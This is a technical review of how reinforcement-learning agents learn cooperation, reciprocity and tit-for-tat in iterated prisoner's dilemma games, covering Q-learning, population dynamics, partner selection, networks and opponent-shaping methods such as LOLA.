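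Such chance errors can carry Q-learners out of mutual defection even though always-defect is stable. Geng and colleagues showed that the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions in each update, and that learners escape faster with smaller batches. Small random disturbances did not get Wolfe and Plotkin's pairs of gradient learners out of defection. They changed those learners' action probabilities only slightly, whereas a disturbance that reverses the order of two Q-values makes a Q-learner switch to a different action.

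A map in Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, shows how the learning rate and discount factor combine for two players with an exploration rate of 0.01. It has three regions:

- Cooperation is high when the learning rate is small and the discount factor is large. The players use win-stay lose-shift here.
- Cooperation is moderate when the learning rate is small but the players are short-sighted.
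- Elsewhere, where players discard past experience quickly or give the future too little weight, they defect.

Near the boundaries of the high-cooperation region, one player can earn noticeably more than the other. The map is for a mild dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other's by 1.2. Win-stay lose-shift is stable in this dilemma for any γ above 0.2, so cooperation between players with γ below 0.2 must have another source.

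The same settings can produce defection when the dilemma is stronger. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) followed pairs of learners starting from each of the 16 combinations of their policies. At a dilemma strength of 0.1, mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome, and at 0.4 only mutual defection was. At 0.2 and 0.3 both were stable, and the starting Q-tables determined which one the pair reached.

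### Cooperation through synchronised errors

Q-learners can also cooperate without any memory of the last round. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied learners that keep only two value estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. These agents can't reward or punish an opponent's last move because they don't remember it.

In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, two players each have two dollars and decide whether to invest them. An investment grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split the proceeds equally, so investing costs a player a net 2 − g and gives the other player g. Banchio and Mantegazza ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds for each of 11 values of g, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and optimistic starting values. The learners settled on defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most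 of the time, with irregular interruptions.

The interruptions are part of how the agents keep cooperating. While both players cooperate, each updates its value for cooperating almost every round. Occasionally one explores defection against a cooperator, and the high reward raises its value for defecting. Eventually that value exceeds its value for cooperating, and the player switches to defecting. Its opponent soon does the same, since cooperating with a defector yields a low reward. Once both defect, the value of defecting falls quickly. They now cooperate only when exploring, so the value of cooperating stays close to its level during mutual cooperation. Cooperating soon has the higher value again, and both return to it.

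Each learner therefore compares the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection. This comparison favours cooperation, but it is misleading because defecting earns more in any given round whatever the opponent does. The players explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each player's payoffs depend on the other's actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

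For learners that start with identical tables and update in very small steps, they proved that this kind of cooperation can persist only if

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.29. At ε = 0.1, their equations imply that suitably initialised learners prefer cooperation about 94 per cent of the time, in a game where win-stay lose-shift can't be stable. The discount factor doesn't appear in the condition, so players could sustain these cycles even if they gave the future no weight. That would be impossible if cooperation depended on the threat of retaliation.

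This cooperation is accidental. A copy of an agent frozen during training would always cooperate or always defect, apart from exploration, depending on when it was frozen. Banchio and Mantegazza also proved that agents that update their estimates for both moves at the same speed avoid the cycles and learn to defect.

### What Q-learners play after training

A high cooperation rate could thus come from win-stay lose-shift, from synchronised errors or from something else. To tell these apart, Kasberger and colleagues classified the strategies the agents learned. They used three games. In all of them, mutual defection gave each player 25, a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator got 12, while mutual cooperation gave each player 32, 40 or 48, depending on the game. They ran each game 1,000 times for every combination of four discount factors, from 0.5 to 0.95, and memories of one, two or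 three rounds. The agents explored less as training went on, and training ended once neither agent's policy had changed for a billion rounds.

To classify the results, the researchers made one player depart from its strategy in three rounds of a 50-round match and recorded how the other responded. For agents with one round of memory, they could check the classifications against the Q-tables, and they found only minor differences.

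Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor and the payoff for cooperating, but at the paper's main settings average cooperation did not exceed 60 per cent in any game. When agents remembered one round, the most common strategies were always-defect, win-stay lose-shift, tit-for-tat and lose-shift (called win-shift lose-shift in the paper). Grim trigger hardly ever appeared.

Lose-shift was the most common strategy when the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48 and the discount factor was at least 0.9. It cooperates only after both players have defected, so it never reciprocates an opponent's cooperation in the next round. Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 36.5 per round instead of the 48 they would get from sustained cooperation. These agents stopped at the second step of the learning path that Bertrand and colleagues described.

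Q-learners sometimes find tit-for-tat, although it isn't stable. Tit-for-tat and its close variants made up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of their strategies in the games most favourable to cooperation. These strategies probably persist because exploration fades. Once two players cooperate in every round and no longer explore, they update only the table entries for mutual cooperation, so whatever responses they had to a defection stay unchanged. In laboratory experiments on the same games, people relied much more on conditional rules that start from cooperation. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of human strategies at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 with the two higher cooperation payoffs.

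More exploration during training had opposite effects on cooperation in different games. Kasberger and colleagues raised the average number of times that random exploration alone would visit each table entry from 20 to 1,000. For agents with one round of memory and a discount factor of 0.95, cooperation fell by 30 percentage points when the payoff for mutual cooperation was 32 and rose by 29 points when it was 40. Win-stay lose-shift can be stable only in the second of these games, so part of the explanation seems to be that better estimates remove mistaken cooperation and strengthen worthwhile cooperation. Something else must also matter, because at a discount factor of 0.9 cooperation fell by 20 points in the second game too, even though win-stay lose-shift is still stable there.

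Slower learning didn't always help either. In that last game, cutting the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.05 reduced cooperation from about 40 to 16 per cent. A Q-table entry updated 20 times keeps 36 per cent of its random starting value at the lower rate and 4 per cent at the higher one, so the slow learners may have had too little experience before exploration faded.

Longer memory made little difference to how much the agents cooperated. At the main settings, cooperation averaged 3 points lower with two rounds of memory than with one, and 7 points lower with three. Across all the learning settings, cooperation was higher with longer memory, but only by about 1 point or less. With longer memory, win-stay lose-shift became rarer and the tit-for-tat family became more common, though most of the learned strategies still used only the last round.

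Agents also reached tit-for-tat when Geng and colleagues let them choose among complete reactive strategies instead of single moves. These agents used an actor-critic method, a type of policy-gradient learning, and judged each strategy by its long-run payoff against the current population. They moved from always-defect to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat. After that, they cycled among generous tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and a reversed tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent.

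### Memory-two bilateral reciprocity

The learned strategy closest to tit-for-tat came from a training scheme that differed from ordinary self-play in several ways. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, gave Q-learners two rounds of memory and found a rule they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It copies the opponent's last move, with two exceptions:

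- If it cooperated in the first round and the opponent defected, it cooperates again in the second.
- If both players have defected in each of the last two rounds, it cooperates.

Two players using this rule both cooperate from the second round if only one of them opens with defection, and from the third if both do. Two tit-for-tat players would never reach mutual cooperation after either opening. The rule is still strongly conditional. Against a constant defector it cooperates in one round out of three, so with b = 2 and c = 1 that defector averages about 0.67 per round, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

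Su and colleagues trained 49 learners alongside 49 "mentors", players with fixed strategies. The mentors used seven rules, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and harsher strategies that eventually defect forever. All seven responded to the opponent's behaviour. A learner was equally likely to face a mentor or another learner. The new rule emerged more often when learners met mentors more frequently, though it also appeared in some runs with fewer such meetings.

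The payoffs also made cooperation easier to learn. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and only 0.1 for mutual defection, compared with 3 and 1 in the game used for testing. A learner's reward for each move was 0.8 times its payoff in that round. If its average payoff over the 20-round match was at least as high as its opponent's, it also received 0.2 times that average. This bonus gave the learner a reason not to fall behind, which its own payoff alone would not. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can find a close relative of tit-for-tat with suitable opponents and an adjusted reward. It does not show that two independent learners will find it by themselves.

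*Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a later study, uses the name much more broadly, for all 65,534 deterministic memory-two rules other than always-cooperate and always-defect. Its finding that such rules made up 61 per cent of an evolved population is therefore weak evidence about this particular rule.

The two exceptions mainly help players recover from bad openings, which were common in training because every match began with random moves. Neither exception applies after a single accidental defection later in a match, so two players following the rule then take turns defecting, just as tit-for-tat players do. In evolutionary simulations, the rule dominated when players made the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, but at 5 per cent it shared the lead with generous tit-for-tat.

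## How the mix of opponents changes what is learned

A learner that always faces the same reactive opponent has no reason to reciprocate, because some unconditional strategy earns at least as much. But if some opponents reciprocate and others always defect, the learner can earn more by cooperating with the first kind and defecting against the second, and tit-for-tat does both. The experimenter can supply this mix, or it can arise in a population whose members all learn at the same time.

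### One tit-for-tat opponent

If the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding the best reply is an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, reduces the problem for tit-for-tat to two states, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. The learner's last move alone determines the state. The earlier Q-learning example had the same two states, and cooperating was the better move in both.

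Under other payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat can be to alternate between defection and cooperation. Garrido-Merchán uses a common version of the game in which a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore gives up 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, which makes it attractive to defect when tit-for-tat cooperates and cooperate when it defects. At γ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81, steady cooperation 7.5 and steady defection 6.5. Steady cooperation becomes the best reply only once γ reaches 2/3. In the donation game, cooperating gives up the same amount whatever the opponent does, so no range of γ makes alternation the best reply.

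Rachum's short program *Experiment for showing how reciprocity can be taught* (2022) trains a neural network against a hard-coded tit-for-tat player, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Matches last ten rounds, and each payoff is 2 lower than in the running example. Before training, the network averaged −14.05 per match, almost exactly what random play earns. After 3,000 rounds of training, it averaged −12.24. In a sample match where it always made its more probable move, it cooperated in all ten rounds.

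Rachum presents this as a way to teach reciprocity, but the reward gave the network no incentive to learn it. Tit-for-tat never defected in the sample match, so the match doesn't show how the network would respond to a defection. During training, the network met defections only as retaliation for its own. Except in the last round, it scored most by cooperating again immediately, so the reward favoured cooperating after either move.

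The network also did not learn the best reply. Its input included the round number, so it could have learned to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns −9. Its average of −12.24 is what a player would earn with about a 72 per cent chance of cooperating in every round.

### Adding opponents that always defect

Suppose that a learner at p = q = 0.5 meets tit-for-tat in half of its matches and always-defect in the other half. Its gradient is the average of the gradients from the two kinds of match. With b = 2 and c = 1, the components are:

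| Opponents | Component for p | Component for q |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat only | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always-defect only | 0 | −1 |
| Always-cooperate only | −1 | 0 |
| Half tit-for-tat, half always-defect | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| One third of each | −0.17 | −0.17 |

No single opponent in the table both raises p and lowers q, but the half-and-half mix of tit-for-tat and always-defect does, because the two probabilities are trained mostly against different opponents. The learner uses p only after the opponent has cooperated, and in this mix only tit-for-tat cooperates. It uses q after the opponent has defected, and two-thirds of those rounds are against always-defect. The opponent's last move is therefore evidence of which opponent the learner is facing, which makes it worth responding to.

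If the learner keeps taking small steps against the same mix, p reaches 1 while q is still about 0.29. Then q falls to 0, and the learner ends at tit-for-tat.

Always-cooperate players reward the learner for defecting after cooperation, which pushes p down. If x, y and z are the shares of tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect players, the component for p is x/2 − y and the component for q is x/2 − z. A learner starting from random play moves toward tit-for-tat only if there are fewer than half as many always-cooperate players as tit-for-tat players, and more than half as many always-defect players as tit-for-tat players.

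Like two-number strategies, sequence models, which read the whole history of a match, converge to cooperation when trained against a mixed pool of opponents, according to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026).

### Scores over a whole match

Another way to judge a mix is to compare what complete strategies earn in it. Over ten rounds, the scores are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
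|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Always-defect** | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat averages 10x + 10y − z and always-defect averages 2x + 20y. Tit-for-tat therefore scores higher when

8x > 10y + z.

Tit-for-tat also outscores always-cooperate whenever there are any defectors. If the opponents play only tit-for-tat or always-defect, tit-for-tat outscores always-defect over 10 rounds once it makes up more than a ninth of them. With one third of each of the three strategies, always-defect wins by 7.33 to 6.33. Over n rounds, tit-for-tat outscores always-defect when (n − 2)x > ny + z, where x, y and z are the shares of opponents playing tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect. If unconditional cooperators are as common as tit-for-tat players, this condition can't hold however long the match is.

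A gradient learner can miss tit-for-tat even when tit-for-tat scores highest. Suppose the opponents are 50 per cent tit-for-tat, 30 per cent always-cooperate and 20 per cent always-defect. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat averages 7.8, always-defect 7 and always-cooperate 6. But at p = q = 0.5 the gradient is −0.05 for p and +0.05 for q, which points directly away from tit-for-tat. The learner compares only small changes to its present play, and near random play the effects of those changes are a poor guide to how a fully reciprocal strategy would score.

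### A population of learners

The mix stays fixed in these examples, but in a population of learners it changes as they learn, because they are each other's opponents. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners with reactive strategies, initially spread evenly over (p, q) pairs from 0.001 to 0.999. In each learning step, every agent played every other agent and moved along the gradient of its average payoff. The benefit was 1 and the cost 1/2, so the reciprocity threshold was 1/2, as in the running example.

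In one version, all agents had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average. The population with equal rates ended at always-defect, while the one with unequal rates approached generous tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to 1/2, and earned almost as much as unconditional cooperators would. Its agents still played conditionally, because they retaliated against about half of all defections.

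Both populations become less cooperative at first. Only an eighth of the initial strategies reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so both p and q fall wherever they aren't already at the minimum. If an agent starts at tit-for-tat, its p falls by about 0.03 in the first step with a learning rate of 0.2, but by less than 0.002 with a rate of 0.01.

This difference matters because the direction of the gradient soon changes. Once nearly everyone defects, q falls far faster than p. Slow learners that started with a high p have lost little of it by then, so some of them are still strong reciprocators when q reaches its minimum throughout the population. With equal rates, everyone moves at full speed through the early phase, when p is falling too. The average p is then higher than in the population with unequal rates, but the highest p is lower.

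The maximum matters because one act of cooperation between two strong reciprocators can start a long run of mutual cooperation, which makes a still higher p more valuable. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula for the gradient at this stage, with b = 2 and c = 1, an agent with a degree of reciprocity of 0.9 has its p pushed up about 42 times as strongly by an opponent like itself as it is pushed down by an always-defect opponent. If those are the only two kinds of opponent, the agent raises its p as long as just over 2 per cent of them are reciprocators. An always-defect agent facing the same two kinds starts raising its p only when about 40 per cent are reciprocators.

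Wolfe and Plotkin tested the role of this stage by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they switched it to a single, sufficiently low rate, and the other population still ended in defection when they switched it to unequal rates. Unequal rates therefore matter early on, while there is still reciprocity to preserve.

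From there, the reciprocators raised their p to the maximum and then became more forgiving. The defectors followed, with the fast learners changing first. By step 5,800 every agent had the highest possible p, and q averaged 0.41. As the average q approached 1/2, a few agents began to exploit the others' forgiveness by lowering their p, and most of the population responded by forgiving less. That made exploitation less profitable, and all but one of the exploiters went back to the maximum p. The remaining exploiter still had a p of 0.68 when the simulation ended at step 25,000. In a much longer run with a weighted sample of 125 agents, that agent also came very close to generous tit-for-tat.

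Populations with unequal rates also recovered from disturbances. In 500 trials for each kind of population, Wolfe and Plotkin moved a random fraction of the 250 agents slightly away from generous tit-for-tat. With unequal rates, every agent returned to the maximum p in every trial, while no agent did in any trial with equal rates.

### How far the population result reaches

The evidence that populations end in defection is stronger than the evidence that they end in cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population meeting a certain condition on its reciprocity must end at always-defect, and the population with equal rates met that condition by step 1,900. Their corresponding theorem for tit-for-tat holds only if forgiveness stays at its minimum, which it doesn't in the full model, so only simulations support the cooperative outcome.

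In those simulations, Wolfe and Plotkin varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, with 25 repetitions each. A higher ratio made cooperation more common. At some intermediate ratios, only populations with widely differing learning rates cooperated, and at the lowest ratios no spread of rates produced cooperation. Under the same conditions, repetitions with populations of 10 often ended differently, while those with populations of 1,000 almost always ended the same way.

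A population with equal learning rates also settled near generous tit-for-tat when each update contained a little random noise, unlike the isolated pairs.

The most demanding assumption is probably that starting strategies vary widely. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that slow learning can preserve strong reciprocity but can't create it. New policies often start close to random play, as Hutter's did. A population of such learners would contain no strong reciprocators to preserve, so giving the learners different learning rates might change little.

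### Changing partners between matches

Learners with equal rates had already reached cooperation in a model from McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021). The 1,000 learners remembered one round and took one gradient step after each match. Matches averaged 10,000 rounds, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Garrido-Merchán's example.

When the learners stayed in fixed pairs, most ended in mutual defection. A few pairs learned to cooperate, which left the average payoff slightly above 1. When every learner got a random new partner after each match, the average payoff fell at first but then rose to 3, the value of full cooperation. The population also did well without exact gradients, when each learner tried a nearby strategy and kept it if it earned more against the current partner.

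McAvoy and colleagues also simulated learners restricted to reactive strategies, which makes what they learned easier to see. After 400 steps most were close to always-defect, but some remained near tit-for-tat and gave the others a reason to cooperate. By step 10,000 the population reciprocated cooperation and forgave a limited share of defections, so these learners also ended up playing conditionally.

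In a different dilemma, steady cooperation earned 3 per round, while taking turns exploiting each other earned an average of 4. Large, well-mixed populations learned to take turns, so learning in a population can produce coordination more elaborate than mutual cooperation. But in a game where the players had to settle on who would get the better outcome, fixed pairs did so easily and players with random partners did worse.

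Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the cooperation in this earlier model to brief encounters and the cooperation in their own to differences in learning rate, but the contrast is less clear than that. McAvoy and colleagues also derived an equation for an infinitely large population of reactive learners that all learn at the same speed, where only the average gradient over partners matters. This population also ended close to full cooperation.

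The two models differ in other ways that could affect the result, including their payoffs and starting strategies. McAvoy and colleagues mostly drew the starting probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. For reactive strategies, this starts about 4 per cent of learners close to tit-for-tat (p above 0.9 and q below 0.1), compared with 1 per cent for an even spread. Yet their learners with one round of memory did similarly well from an even spread. Neither paper isolates the cause. All the successful populations contain some strong reciprocators once most of the others defect.

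### Choosing a partner

All these learners have to play whomever they meet, but Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let Q-learning agents choose their partners. In every round, each of the 20 agents saw every other agent's last move, picked a partner, and played one game of the prisoner's dilemma with it. One neural network chose the partner and another chose whether to cooperate. Each agent's only reward was its own payoff from the game.

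With random partners, the agents learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice, they passed through several phases, which were similar across 14 runs:

1. Everyone learns to defect, because the agents don't yet know how to choose a partner.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, agents increasingly choose partners that cooperated last time, and exploit them.
3. From about episode 5,000, agents that others choose often learn to defect against partners whose last move was a defection. Exploitation becomes less profitable.
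4. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation is the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of chosen partners cooperated in their last game. Cooperation is mostly stable after episode 15,000.

The playing network's only input was the other agent's last move, so it could learn just four strategies: tit-for-tat, its reverse, always cooperating and always defecting. Anastassacos and colleagues counted how many agents used each, and most ended up with tit-for-tat. The Q-learners therefore learned to base their moves on the other agent's last move, as well as to cooperate more often.

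In this version of tit-for-tat, unlike the usual one, a partner's last move may have been against somebody else, so the agent is responding to the partner's reputation. An agent that has just punished a defector therefore looks like a defector itself, and others become less likely to choose it. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and tended to earn the highest rewards, while benefiting from the tit-for-tat players who kept defectors in check. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that cooperation would be at risk without enough tit-for-tat players.

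More exploration took the population through the phases faster but left it less cooperative at the end. With too little exploration, the agents didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

Letting every agent see everyone's last move is a strong assumption, and cooperation doesn't always require it. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* that their populations could reach and sustain cooperation with as few as one observer per game.

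### More cooperation without conditional moves

Partner selection can also raise cooperation among agents that cannot reciprocate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies policy-gradient learners whose whole strategy is a single probability of cooperating. A fixed rule assigns their partners. It keeps two agents together if both cooperated and otherwise gives the learner a random new partner.

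We can calculate how much cooperation gains from this rule in a two-round episode. Let y be a partner's probability of cooperating, which varies across the population with mean μ and variance Var(y). If the learner defects in the first round, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. If the learner cooperates, its partner stays with probability y and then cooperates again with probability y, while a partner who leaves is replaced by a new one. Averaged over all partners, including replacements, a learner that cooperated in the first round meets cooperation in the second with probability μ + Var(y).

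Cooperating in the first round therefore makes cooperation from the second-round partner more likely by Var(y). The variance does the job that the degree of reciprocity does in a match with one opponent. A higher probability of cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds but brings this benefit only once, so it pays when

b · Var(y) > 2c.

The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c. The running example, with b = 2 and c = 1, therefore can't meet this condition in two rounds. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet because a good partnership can last. The reverse rule, which keeps two agents together only if both defected, gives the same two-round condition, because a defector then risks being stuck with another defector. Russell and colleagues proved that the average learning dynamics lead to defection under rules that always keep partners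 or always replace them.

The simulations used 1,000 agents and a benefit (b = 3) thirty times the cost (c = 0.1). Under either of the two selective rules, the population split into a group that nearly always cooperated and a group that nearly always defected. The starting strategies had a variance of 0.05, so the two-round condition initially fell just short, at 0.15 against a threshold of 0.2. Randomness in learning can close this gap by spreading the agents' strategies apart. Even when all agents started with a cooperation probability of 0.5, a high enough learning rate produced a group of cooperators.

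None of these agents learned conditional play. Each agent acts on a single probability, whatever its partner did. Only the matching rule responds to behaviour, and the experimenters fixed that rule in advance.

### Networks and information about opponents

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks. In each interaction, an agent played a randomly chosen neighbour and saw that neighbour's last move. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, which made cooperating fairly attractive. They generated 100 networks of each of three standard types and trained the agents for 100,000 rounds on each network.

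Agents defected more in densely connected networks and in those where agents were only a few steps apart. In random networks, which link each pair of agents with a fixed probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2. In networks where a few agents have many links, mutual defection never exceeded 60 per cent of interactions when agents were on average more than three steps apart, but it exceeded 80 per cent in many networks where the average was below 2.5.

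Son and colleagues explain the effect of density by comparing it to a lower discount factor. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to keep meeting opponents that use the same strategy, so it has less chance to learn that cooperating with a reciprocator pays off later. This doesn't explain the results for the third type of network, where the links were rearranged but the average number of neighbours stayed the same. The researchers suggest that shorter paths let defection spread faster in that network. Rearranging the links also makes an agent's neighbours less likely to be neighbours of each other, so path length may not be the only cause.

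A variety of opponents seems to help reciprocity only if each encounter lasts long enough for partners to answer each other's moves. This may explain why the network results differ from those of McAvoy and colleagues, whose learners cooperated more when they mixed more widely. Those learners changed partners only between matches of thousands of rounds, whereas the agents on networks could face a different opponent after every move. The agents on networks also faced the reputation problem from the partner-choice experiment, in which an agent that punishes a defector looks like a defector to whoever meets it next.

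The network results show how much the agents cooperated, but not which rule they followed. Son and colleagues measured the share of mutual defection, which can fall either because more agents retaliate against defection or because more cooperate unconditionally.

In a second experiment, all 32 agents could choose any of the others as a partner. Son and colleagues varied how many of an opponent's past moves an agent could see (1, 5 or 10) and whether it could see the opponent's identity. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times for 200,000 rounds. When agents couldn't see identities, the final level of mutual cooperation didn't differ significantly between the three history lengths. When they could see identities but only one past move, mutual cooperation rose to about 40 per cent of interactions and then fell to around 20 per cent. With identities and 5 or 10 past moves visible, it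 ended above 50 per cent.

Knowing other agents' identities helped exploiters more than cooperators. A defector only needs to learn which agent it can safely exploit. A cooperative agent attracts many partners, and if it relies on identities, it has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. A longer record of past moves makes it easier to learn one response to all defectors.

Longer records also made exploitation easier. An agent that sees only one past move can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator that happened to cooperate last time, so exploiting anyone is risky. Over ten moves the two look different, and exploiters can pick out the unconditional cooperators. Without identities, mutual cooperation had spread by about round 50,000 when agents saw one move, but peaked only around round 100,000 when they saw 5 or 10. Son and colleagues attribute the eventual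 recovery to cooperators learning to retaliate. This is plausible given the earlier partner-choice experiment, but they report measurements of outcomes and inequality between agents, which don't show directly how many agents had become retaliators.

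## Training against opponents that also learn

The learners described so far treat the other agents' policies as fixed when they compute their updates. A learner that drops this assumption can have a reason to reciprocate even with a single partner. In an earlier example, a player at (0.9, 0.1) soon stopped reciprocating, although continuing would have taught its partner to cooperate and raised its own reward later.

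### An extra term for the opponent's next step

Foerster and colleagues put this gain into the gradient with a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. An independent learner follows the slope of V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected reward given its own parameters θ¹ and the opponent's parameters θ². A LOLA learner follows the slope of V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its expected reward after the opponent's next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is an independent learner, so

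Δθ² = η ∇₂V²,

where V² is the opponent's expected reward, ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ², and η is the size of the opponent's step. For small steps,

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹.

The learner's own policy affects Δθ², because it determines which changes are profitable for the opponent. LOLA therefore adds one term to the ordinary gradient:

η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The factor ∇₂V¹ measures how much the learner gains from each change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how the learner's policy alters the opponent's next learning step.

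Suppose both players are at (0.5, 0.5) in the game with b = 2 and c = 1. By the gradient formulas for reactive strategies, the opponent's next step changes its p and q by a total of η(2r₁ − 1), where r₁ is the learner's degree of reciprocity. Each probability applies in half of the rounds, and each extra act of cooperation is worth 2 to the learner, so that step is worth η(2r₁ − 1). This value increases with r₁. It adds a term to the learner's gradient, +2η for p and −2η for q, that points toward tit-for-tat.

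The ordinary gradient at this point is −0.5 for both probabilities. With the extra term it becomes −0.5 + 2η for p and −0.5 − 2η for q, so p rises if η is above 1/4. No single reactive opponent with a fixed strategy could produce this combination.

Under mutual defection, when both players are at (0, 0), the ordinary gradient for p is zero, but the extra term is still +4η because a higher p would let the opponent gain by starting to cooperate.

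LOLA tends toward reciprocity because it treats the opponent's learning step as something it can influence. An older method called look-ahead also predicts that step, but only looks for the best reply to the predicted policy. According to Zhao and colleagues, look-ahead leads to unconditional defection.

### What LOLA achieved in 2017

Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of LOLA learners with pairs of independent learners over 50 training runs, using exact gradients. Mutual cooperation gave a payoff of −1 and mutual defection −2. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and the independent pairs −1.98. They put the probability of playing tit-for-tat at 81.0 per cent for LOLA and 20.8 per cent for independent learning. The second figure makes independent learning look more successful than it was, because the average payoff would have been about −1.8 if a fifth of those runs had ended in mutual tit-for-tat.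 When the learners had to estimate gradients from sampled matches, LOLA's probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66.4 per cent and its average payoff to −1.17.

*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat in this game. After adding 2 to the payoffs to match the units of the running example, two independent learners earned 0.01 each. When one switched to LOLA, it earned 0.72 and the other earned 0.46. When both used LOLA, each earned 0.96. Switching to LOLA raised a player's payoff whichever of the two rules the other player used, which suggests that selfish agents would want to use it.

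Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version of LOLA, which assumes that the opponent is itself using LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA learner it earned 0.83, less than the 0.96 another ordinary LOLA learner would have earned. They saw no sign of an arms race toward higher-order versions, though they tested only the second order.

### LOLA's weaknesses and its successors

The basic version of LOLA needs direct access to its opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA agents that estimated the opponent's policy from its moves, in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60 per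 cent when they had to estimate them. Independent learners took coins of either colour.

LOLA's outcome also depends on how a policy stores its probabilities. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the table of five probabilities so that some parameters affected several probabilities. The new table could still express all the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs. LOLA also became less reliable when a neural network replaced the table, especially in games where cooperation brought smaller gains.

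Their alternative, proximal LOLA, searches for the policy with the highest payoff after the opponent's next learning step, minus a penalty for changing the agent's behaviour too much. The penalty depends on the action probabilities rather than the policy's parameters, so two agents that behave identically should receive the same update, though this holds only approximately in the practical version. With networks that had memory of the whole match, and with c/b about 1/2 as in the running example, LOLA agents often learned to always defect, while proximal LOLA produced the conditional cooperators described earlier. Proximal LOLA takes a lot of computation because each update usually requires many simulated matches.

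LOLA assumes that its opponent is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* calls their behaviour "arrogant", since each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. It proposes a method that learns mutually consistent update rules for the two players. Another successor, stable opponent shaping, combines LOLA with look-ahead, which *LOQA* (2024) credits with strong guarantees of convergence.

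LOLA also considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removes this limit with a method called M-FOS, which treats the opponent's whole learning process as a larger game. Each turn of the larger game is a complete match, after which the opponent updates its policy. As *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) explains, the shaping agent observes the previous match and maximises its total reward over all matches, using any standard reinforcement-learning method. It can therefore accept a loss now to change what the opponent does many updates later. It also doesn't have to differentiate through the opponent's learning rule.

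Piche and colleagues' best response shaping differentiates through an opponent that plays a best response to the agent, rather than through the opponent's next small learning step.

### What a far-sighted selfish agent learns

An agent that looks far enough ahead has little reason to stop at fair cooperation. Suppose that it plays (p, 0) with p above 1/2 and that its opponent eventually learns the best reply. The agent's reciprocity exceeds the threshold, so the opponent's best reply is to cooperate always. The agent then earns 2 − p per round and the opponent 2p − 1:

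| Agent's strategy | Agent earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| (0.7, 0) | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

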